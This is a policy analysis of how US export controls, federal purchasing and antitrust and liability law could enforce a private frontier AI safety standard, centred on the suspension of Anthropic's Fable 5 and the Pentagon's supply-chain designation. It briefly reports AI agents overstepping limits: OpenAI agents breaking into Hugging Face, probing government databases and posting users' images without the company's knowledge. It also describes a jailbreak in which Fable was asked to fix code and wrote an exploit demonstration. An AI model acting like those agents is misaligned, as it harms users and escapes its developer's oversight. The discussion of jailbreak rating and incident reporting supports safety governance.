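Remote access is legally harder to control. A customer in Paris who uses an American model sends questions and receives answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

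Chip controls have two limits as a way to enforce a safety standard. An American developer that trains its models in the United States isn't exporting its chips, so it doesn't need an export licence. And BIS can influence a foreign developer only if the developer thinks meeting the standard could help it get a licence, which a Chinese company that expects BIS to refuse every application does not.

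### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to use access to chips as an incentive. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could buy.

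Data-centre operators could apply to become "validated end users", which would let them import chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they would have had to meet baseline security obligations from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). An operator in India, for example, would have had to show that it could protect its chips from theft and misuse. If it later neglected its security, BIS could have withdrawn the permission and cut off its supply of new chips.

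A government could use the same arrangement to enforce a frontier safety standard by offering chips to operators whose customers test their models before release and report serious incidents. The Diffusion Rule didn't require this, since its conditions were mainly meant to stop chips and models from reaching hostile countries. It also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

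The rule was never properly tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation.

### The chip rules in force now

The Trump administration has kept some conditions on chip sales. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. The rule in the Federal Register requires the exporter to certify that the United States has enough of the chips and that the recipient has adequate security. An independent American laboratory must also test how powerful the chips are. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. Nobody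 has to check the models that the buyer trains on the chips.

Another rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule covers companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and their subsidiaries. One Nvidia H100 chip counts for just under 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 chips, which is small by the standards of frontier training.

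Under the rule, BIS will presume that a supplier knew about the forbidden use if a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Operators can't split a large customer's computing among several linked sites to stay under the limit. Those already serving restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

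The November rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers that file reports. It formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The new licence requirements depend on where the chips go and who uses them, so a Chinese developer with excellent safeguards faces the same restrictions as one with none.

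### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said in October 2026 that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He told The Information that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours, according to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. (A jailbreak is a way of getting around a model's safeguards.)

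He was almost certainly describing the suspension of Claude Fable 5 that June. The company, jailbreak, refusal and export controls all match, and Stan's article links his remark to that case. The evidence for the two hours is weaker.

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of organisations doing cyber defence. On Thursday Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards.

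Officials told Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday to withdraw the models within 90 minutes, according to an Axios report summarised in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026). Citing Politico, Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* reports that Amodei argued in three calls with senior officials that they had misunderstood the problem. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

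The letter therefore came more than four hours after the demand and nearly three hours after the deadline. Michael could still be right if Anthropic gave its final refusal after about 3:20 p.m., but nobody has published the time of that refusal. Infobae notes that his account appeared without independent confirmation.

The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

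### Was Fable dangerous?

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

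Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company also said government researchers at CAISI had found its safeguards extremely strong.

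Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but other researchers could repeat its test if they had the Amazon report. The government hasn't published comparable evidence. If Anthropic's results are right, withdrawing Fable did little to protect the public from this technique, since attackers could have used another model.

Officials also had older complaints. The Washington Post reported, in an article The Spokesman-Review carried as *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, that Anthropic had given the White House a list of 111 organisations due to receive early access to Mythos. The company later disclosed that about 50 more already had it, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Officials began to consider export controls at that point, weeks before Amazon's warning. A person close to Anthropic disputed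 that it had withheld a partner's name.

This history makes it harder to see the case as enforcement of a safety standard. No published standard specified how serious a jailbreak had to be to require a developer to withdraw a model, and officials were already worried about who had access to Mythos.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter and that its legal basis did not fit the order well. The department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a limited group of countries, but the order covered all foreign nationals. The department also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies.

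The main legal difficulty is whether using Fable counts as a "release" of technology. BIS can treat a release to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, but Fable users receive only answers and never see the model's weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't necessarily a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

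The government could reply that access to a model might give away part of the technology, because competitors can train their own models on a large number of its answers, a process called distillation. But BIS excludes the finished, machine-readable form of software from its deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government could also argue that particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. This argument is more convincing for restricting those answers than for banning the whole model.

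Rozenshtein thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework, while the Harvard essay called its basis novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Most BIS decisions are also exempt from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A developer that received a similar letter might therefore lose weeks of sales before learning whether the order was legal.

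### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

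Anthropic agreed to work with the government on security for future models and to report malicious activity involving them. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the controls if the company broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models, help from its staff, and computing power for research. These concessions are useful, and CAISI could not have compelled Anthropic to make some of them.

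The episode also produced a draft standard for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic started working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a technique by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would not have ended the argument in June, but it would have made the argument more specific.

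The government has also influenced releases without issuing an order. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that in June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI objected to making such requests permanent. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, argued in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the treatment of Fable had made the government's voluntary safety regime mandatory in practice. He is probably right about its effect on American developers, since any of them could now receive a similar letter, although there is still no published rule they could follow to avoid one.

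### How a government sets conditions as a buyer

Agencies can put conditions in their contracts, require a security authorisation, follow government-wide buying guidance, or refuse to use a supplier.

Contract clauses are the most flexible tool. Defence contractors generally have 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect protected military information. An agency could write a similar clause requiring developers to report AI agents that escape their limits. It would have a contractual claim against a developer that kept quiet, as OpenAI did at first about the Medicare intrusion. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

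Cloud services generally need authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP before federal agencies can use them. An assessor checks the service against security controls that NIST publishes, such as limits on who can reach the data. A chatbot could pass because its servers are secure, even if it would help a user plan a biological attack. The government could add frontier safety to this process, but it would first need a test that assessors could apply consistently.

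In April 2025, OMB published government-wide guidance on buying and using AI. It told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, and stop suppliers from training models on non-public government data without permission. These rules mainly cover how an agency uses a model and don't require the developer to follow a frontier safety framework.

Presidents can also use purchasing rules to pursue other priorities. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and in December OMB issued instructions for writing that requirement into contracts. This took five months and required no new law. The government could require SAFA certification in much the same way, and a later president could remove the requirement just as easily.

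### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

The most severe option is to exclude a supplier, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic in 2026 after a dispute about what the military could do with Claude.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it asked to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

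The designation stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. They may have to certify that they don't use it, report any use they find, and remove it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). They also have to look for indirect uses, such as office software that relies on Claude.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

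The appeals court was interpreting the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which lets agencies exclude suppliers whose products someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the law required malicious intent. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" to include simply operating or controlling a product. It noted that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

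This reasoning could apply to almost any software company, since most of them update their products. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its 13 October request for the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November. By 20 November the court hadn't decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case. The surviving designation remains in force, and Michael has ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

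The Pentagon has a reasonable case. An army can't easily rely on a supplier that may refuse to support an operation, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how to fight wars. But the Pentagon could have bought from someone else without designating Anthropic a security risk. The designation also put pressure on Anthropic's other customers, which an ordinary change of supplier would not have done.

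### What federal business is worth

Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth $200 million in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). This was the maximum over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. OpenAI won a contract of the same size.

| Developer and date | Annualised revenue | $100 million as a share |
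|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Over $5 billion | About 2% |
| Anthropic, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | About 0.15% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Over $40 billion | About 0.25% |

The first revenue figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of a funding round in 2025. The second comes from a single source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), and the third from The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026). Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a year, so it can overstate what a company will earn.

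The table also leaves out other federal customers and agencies that buy models through a cloud provider or a contractor. But even if total federal business were ten times the size of this contract, it would have been only about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue in July 2026. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their products for $1, presumably because they valued the government as a reference or a future customer.

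Losing $100 million wouldn't change the decision in the earlier invented example, where a company gains $1.5 billion by releasing a model early and $0.4 billion by complying. Even if the loss were certain, avoiding it would raise the benefit of complying to only $0.5 billion. The loss of sales to contractors could be much larger. If 5% of Anthropic's sales were to companies that needed a Pentagon-approved model (another invented figure), it could lose more than $3 billion a year. Some contractors might also drop Claude from their civilian work, because using one supplier for everything is simpler.

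Government purchasing power did not change Anthropic's policy. The company kept its two restrictions despite the designation, and its annualised revenue was above $65 billion less than five months later. Other developers may still have decided to avoid a similar fight.

An export control can cost far more. If a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue earned half of it from one model, losing that model would cost about $2.7 billion a month. Fable's suspension probably cost Anthropic much less, because the model was three days old and customers could still use the company's other models.

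### How the two levers compare

| | Export controls | Government purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A letter can take effect within hours; a general rule takes months | A new clause can wait for the next contract; a designation can take effect immediately |
| Reach | A letter can cover a developer's foreign users and staff; chip rules mostly reach companies abroad | Suppliers and, after a designation, their customers' government work |
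| Legal review | Limited, and often too slow to prevent the loss | Available, but two courts reached different results on similar facts |
| Purpose | National security and foreign policy | Whatever the agency needs, including security |

Export controls and government purchasing could both support a private safety standard. BIS could restrict a model that failed an agreed cyber test until the developer fixed it. BIS could also approve chip exports more readily for foreign developers that met the standard. An agency could buy only certified models, which would give developers, especially smaller ones, a reason to join SAFA.

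Export controls and government purchasing could also punish a company for following such a standard. Suppose SAFA told its members to let foreign evaluators test dangerous models. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable before its release, but the June order would have made it illegal for the institute's foreign staff to continue. The order also kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the model they might have needed to repair. If SAFA instead banned fully autonomous weapons, a member that obeyed could face the same supply-chain designation that Anthropic did.

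Export controls could also discourage people from looking for problems. Amazon's researchers found a weakness and the company reported it, as a good safety standard would encourage. The developer's newest product was then suspended for more than two weeks. Unless officials explain which findings justify a suspension, other developers may give outside testers less access or report problems more slowly.

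### Private versions of these controls

Developers already control who can use some of their models. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by businesses from China and other places where it doesn't offer its products. This rule is similar to BIS's test of where a company's ultimate parent is based. The restricted release of Mythos was a kind of private licensing, in which Anthropic approved each end user. The South Korean case shows that checking even fewer than 200 organisations can be hard.

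Chip sellers also pass the government's conditions on to their customers. Under the November rule, an exporter that ships without a licence must warn the recipient that any later restricted use of the chips requires permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A seller could also use its sales contracts to require developers to meet a frontier safety standard, but none is publicly known to do so. A seller that did would lose sales to competitors with easier terms.

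Large companies set conditions for their suppliers too. Microsoft, for example, makes many of its suppliers confirm every year that they meet its data protection requirements. A condition like this could refer to a SAFA certificate.

These private controls work only through contracts. A chip seller can refuse a customer's next order, but it usually can't stop someone else from reselling chips to that customer. BIS can restrict the resale even if the reseller never signed a contract with the original seller.

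## How does existing law restrict private standards, and how can it give them force?

American antitrust law lets rival developers agree on how to test their models, but an agreement to delay releases would be legally risky. SAFA could therefore write most of its planned standards without new legislation, though a common rule for when to stop work might require it. Other laws can give a private standard force. Regulators can treat a company's broken promise to follow it as deception, courts can use it to judge whether a company was careless, and legislators can adopt it or reward companies that follow it.

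### Why a common test is safer than a common delay

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", considering whether the companies have enough power to harm competition and whether the agreement does more harm than good. Someone who wins a private antitrust case can usually collect three times their losses.

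Antitrust law exists largely to stop companies from agreeing to restrict output, meaning how much they supply or how good it is. Suppose three developers each plan to release a model in March. An agreement to wait until June would restrict output. Customers would spend three more months with older models, and no developer would risk losing customers to the other two. If the developers instead agree to test for hacking ability in the same way, each still chooses its own release date, and customers can compare the results.

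A safety motive might not save such an agreement. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one. The society argued that competing on price would lead engineers to cut corners and put up dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the prediction was right. It held that Congress had already chosen competition, so an industry can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition is harmful. Amodei makes a similar argument for a slowdown, that competition pushes developers to move faster than is safe. A court might reject it as a legal defence even if he is right.

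In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) thinks a private agreement made only to restrain innovation is unlikely to work, because the companies would choose the most profitable pace, which would almost certainly be much slower than the best pace for everyone else. He allows that a powerful enough threat might persuade courts to make an exception.

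Developers could agree to hold back any model that fails a test until they have fixed it, a rule that falls between a common test and a common delay. This would delay some releases, but a company could avoid the delay by building a safer model. Hovenkamp thinks members of a standards body may agree not to deploy a product that the body has identified as unsafe.

| Agreement | Who controls the release date | Antitrust risk |
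|---|---|---|
| Use the same test for hacking ability | Each company | Low |
| Warn each other about a jailbreak | Each company | Low, if they don't also exchange prices or release plans |
| Hold back a model that fails the test until it passes | Each company, once its model passes | Moderate, and lower if there is good evidence for the test |
| Release nothing before June | The group | High |

These ratings are estimates, because there is no well-known ruling on a frontier safety agreement.

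### How a standards body can break the law

A standard can also harm competition by excluding a rival's product. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a dispute inside the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many state and local governments adopt. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, faced new competition from plastic conduit. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit at its 1980 meeting. The proposal failed by four votes.

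The steel companies argued that they were only trying to influence future laws, which antitrust law generally allows. The Court disagreed, because the association was a private body and its decision-makers had a financial interest in the result. Hovenkamp notes that the association later reversed its position and that plastic conduit is now common. SAFA's founders wouldn't need to pack a meeting, because they would start with all the votes unless they gave some to outsiders.

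The standards body can be liable too. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), a competitor's representatives used their positions in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to cast doubt on the safety of a rival's boiler part. The Supreme Court held the society responsible, even though it hadn't approved their actions. If SAFA borrowed engineers from its members, it would need to keep them out of decisions about their employers' rivals.

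Courts treat a standards body much more leniently if it follows a fair process. In *Eliason*, a maker of refrigerator doors challenged the National Sanitation Foundation's standards for commercial refrigerators and lost. The court required a challenger to show either that the standards body had treated it worse than its competitors or that the body's conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

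If SAFA required every certified developer to monitor how people use its models, developers of open models couldn't comply. SAFA could probably defend the rule if it published evidence that monitoring prevents serious harm that tests before release can't prevent. The rule would be harder to defend if the founders had merely written down what they already do.

SAFA would also face more antitrust scrutiny as its certificate became more useful for enforcing safety. Refusing a certificate does little damage if nobody asks for one, but if hospitals and insurers insist on it, a refusal could shut a developer out of much of the market.

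The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standards work, including checks on whether products comply. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC in time can also limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, rather than triple that amount. To qualify for the Act's protection, a body must operate openly, balance the interests involved, follow due process, allow appeals and decide by consensus. A body controlled by three developers would struggle to show that it balances interests.

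The Act doesn't cover the companies that take part. Even if SAFA qualified, a plaintiff who had lost $100 million could collect only that much from SAFA but up to $300 million from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The Act also doesn't protect agreements to fix prices or divide markets.

### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Chris Lehane said the same three days after Amodei's essay, when he disclosed the talks with Anthropic and Google.

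Amodei and OpenAI may have been talking about different things. Amodei wanted rivals to coordinate their pace. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reported that the talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow or stop development. OpenAI is probably right that it doesn't need a waiver to discuss test methods or warn a competitor about a dangerous flaw, but it would have much less reason to be confident that it could agree to a shared delay without one.

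Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law already leaves room for this sort of cooperation. They pointed to a past statement by the antitrust agencies that companies may share cybersecurity information, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, as the newsletter AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* explains. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but hadn't issued one by July.

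The agencies' public statements have offered little reassurance. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but also wanted to crack down on unlawful collaborations, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He said this months before the plan for SAFA became public. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, was more hostile in September. He said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, although he stressed that this was his personal opinion.

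Customers can sue even if the agencies do nothing. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed national class. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. The companies allegedly reached this agreement mostly through public statements on the day Amodei published his essay.

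The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) reports that they also don't object if the companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation. This follows the law, which generally lets companies lobby together for a rule that would be illegal if they imposed it themselves.

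The suit may fail on its facts. Public support for an essay isn't necessarily an agreement, and the plaintiffs would have to show that it slowed development. SAFA would face greater legal risk if its members signed a rule that delayed their releases.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. This would help with incident reports but, as described, wouldn't protect an agreement to delay a release. SAFA could meanwhile ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. A favourable letter wouldn't stop customers or competitors from suing.

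### Are the large developers trying to shut out their rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public come to serve the companies they cover. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made this charge when he accused the large laboratories of forming a cartel and objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Daniel Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and Ferguson called it "moat digging".

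The charge has some merit because safety work has large fixed costs. If certification cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of revenue at a company with $65 billion in sales, but a quarter of revenue at one with $200 million.

A slowdown could also save the founders money, because each could spend less on computing without falling behind the others. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI has said it needs no waiver, which seems inconsistent with this report, although other companies may have made the request.

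None of this shows that the safety concerns are false. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, and the lack of a common rule for reporting such attacks helps nobody outside the companies. Gomez also competes with the companies he criticises, so he has a reason to oppose expensive rules. It is better to judge SAFA by its rules than by its founders' motives. A standard that applied only above a high level of capability would raise less suspicion than one that required every developer to buy the same audit.

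### Broken promises

Breaking a private standard carries no legal penalty in itself, but a company that falsely claims to follow one can violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

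If Anthropic advertised that every Claude model had passed SAFA's tests, and one had not, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the White House accord works similarly, because the FTC could punish the companies for breaking their public commitments.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, paid nothing in 2012 when it settled charges of misleading users about their privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that settlement. A developer might therefore pay little for its first broken promise, but could face serious penalties for another once it is under an order.

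The promise also has to be definite. AI Central points out that the accord uses "should" throughout. A company that falsely told customers it had hired an independent auditor would be at greater legal risk than one whose internal controls were less "robust" than critics wanted. This gives lawyers a reason to make safety promises vague, and a company can avoid the risk by making none. An honest company can also change its policy for the future, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

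Ferguson said in August that the FTC's work on AI had focused on companies whose products don't deliver what their marketing promises, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A frontier safety promise could fit this approach, but the FTC would probably find it harder to show that customers cared about a model's ability to help with a nerve agent than to show that they cared about their own data.

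An FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies became public on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord. According to AI Central, it had begun weeks earlier and concerns how the companies contain their agents and disclose incidents. OpenAI's agents had probed government databases and, without the company's knowledge, posted users' images on public websites. The posting of images is closer to the FTC's usual work because it affected customers.

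The FTC planned to demand documents and to compel testimony from executives at both companies and from METR, which had examined several of the incidents. It could therefore learn things that neither SAFA nor a voluntary evaluator has the power to find out. But calling METR to testify might lead developers to share less with outside evaluators, if they expect those evaluators to become witnesses against them.

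An investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law. The FTC must still decide whether to bring a case, and its chairman helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force. The Cato Institute worries that officials could favour or punish particular companies because nobody has defined which sanctions the government may impose under the accord.

### Negligence and industry practice

A person who sues a company for negligence generally has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. Courts often look at what other companies do to decide what is reasonable. They can treat a published standard as evidence, even if the company being sued never agreed to follow it.

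Suppose a developer's agent escapes during a test and destroys a hospital's records. Under SAFA's standard, developers should run such tests on an isolated network, but this developer didn't. The hospital's lawyers could show the jury the standard and argue that a careful developer would have followed it. The developer could reply that its own precautions were just as good. The standard would help both sides by giving them something specific to argue about.

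This is one of the few ways SAFA's rules could affect a company that refuses to join. The Cato Institute likewise says that courts might come to treat the accord as legal custom. It adds that they would have to do so case by case, so other companies might be slow to adopt the practice.

Courts don't have to accept an industry's idea of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs didn't carry radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If SAFA's standard were too weak, a developer that followed it could still be held liable.

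A body that writes a weak standard can also be liable, at least in some states. In 1996, after a patient caught HIV from a transfusion, New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks for negligently failing to recommend a test that could have screened out infected blood. A similar ruling against SAFA would give it a reason to take dangerous capabilities seriously, but might also make it reluctant to write any specific rules.

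Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, argues in *Slippery slop* that negligence law, product liability and consumer protection already apply to AI companies. Several judges have let such cases against AI companies proceed past their first stage. Hovenkamp replies that these laws are enforced only after something has gone wrong. If that worked well enough, it would be hard to explain why so many industries also have standards for products before they go on sale. His objection seems right for an accident that could kill thousands of people.

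### When a law adopts the standard

A legislature or agency can make a private standard compulsory by naming it in a law or regulation, a method lawyers call incorporation by reference. This saves officials from writing hundreds of pages of technical rules, and much of the American building code came about this way. A state could, for instance, require developers to use the 2027 edition of SAFA's test for hacking ability.

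If a state adopted one edition of SAFA's standard and SAFA discovered a better test three months later, the law would still require the old test until the state adopted the new edition. Federal agencies face the same problem, because they generally have to specify an edition and can't adopt later ones automatically. A test for frontier models could easily go out of date before a regulator finished adopting it. A legislature could try to adopt all future editions in advance, but opponents would argue that it had unconstitutionally given its power to a private body.

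A state could avoid this problem much as the EU does with its Code of Practice. The law could require developers to test their models for hacking ability, and an agency could keep a list of acceptable tests and update it quickly.

A law can also depend on a standard that doesn't exist yet. Ignacio Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, notes that laws in Europe and America require AI providers to show that their systems have qualities such as accuracy and robustness, but leave much of the meaning of these terms to standards bodies, which mostly haven't defined them. SAFA might fill some of these gaps by publishing first, which would give it influence over the law without any formal power. That would be useful if its standard is good, but its members could also write the standard to suit themselves.

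### Rewards for certified companies

Lawmakers can leave a standard voluntary and reward the companies that follow it. Under federal children's privacy rules, for example, the FTC can approve an industry group's privacy programme, and companies that follow it are treated as complying with the rules. The FTC can withdraw its approval if the group does a poor job.

Ohio offers a weaker reward. Since 2018, a business that follows a recognised cybersecurity standard has had a legal defence if someone sues it after a data breach. The private payment card standard can count towards qualifying for that defence. California's SB 813 proposed a similar defence for certified AI developers.

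The Dispatch explains that the incentive depends on companies fearing the courts. A developer that can't predict how a judge will treat it may accept a private inspector in exchange for protection. If the courts became more predictable or more lenient, the developer would have less reason to seek certification.

The reward may also be too small to change the hardest decisions. As an invented example, suppose a developer thinks it has a 1% chance each year of losing a $20 billion lawsuit, so its expected loss is $200 million a year. If certification would halve any damages, it is worth $100 million a year to the company. That is enough to pay for a good audit, but not to justify a two-month delay that costs $1.5 billion.

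A liability shield may leave victims with less money, even if the certifier made a mistake. It also attracts companies to the most lenient certifier. A government could reduce both problems by inspecting certifiers and limiting the shield to minor mistakes, but it would need its own experts.

The Justice Department could offer a less formal reward. On 5 November 2026 it announced its own AI task force, which will write guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to The National Law Review. Prosecutors might be more lenient with certified companies if they saw a SAFA certificate as a sign of a serious compliance programme. The memorandum that set up the task force contains no such promise, and the task force's job also includes advising on laws that avoid "burdensome regulation".

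### What Congress is considering

Several federal proposals would do more than encourage private standards. None had become law when last reported.

| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Put many of the accord's principles into law | Before Congress in late September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Create a federal framework for AI | Discussion draft, released by June 2026 |
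| Proposal by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Require safeguards and give the government a role in testing | Under negotiation in mid-September |
| Banks–Schiff proposal | Protect some sharing of information from antitrust law | Reportedly added to the annual defence bill by mid-September |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) blueprint | Set minimum federal standards and have the government check them | A proposal by an advocacy group, not a bill |

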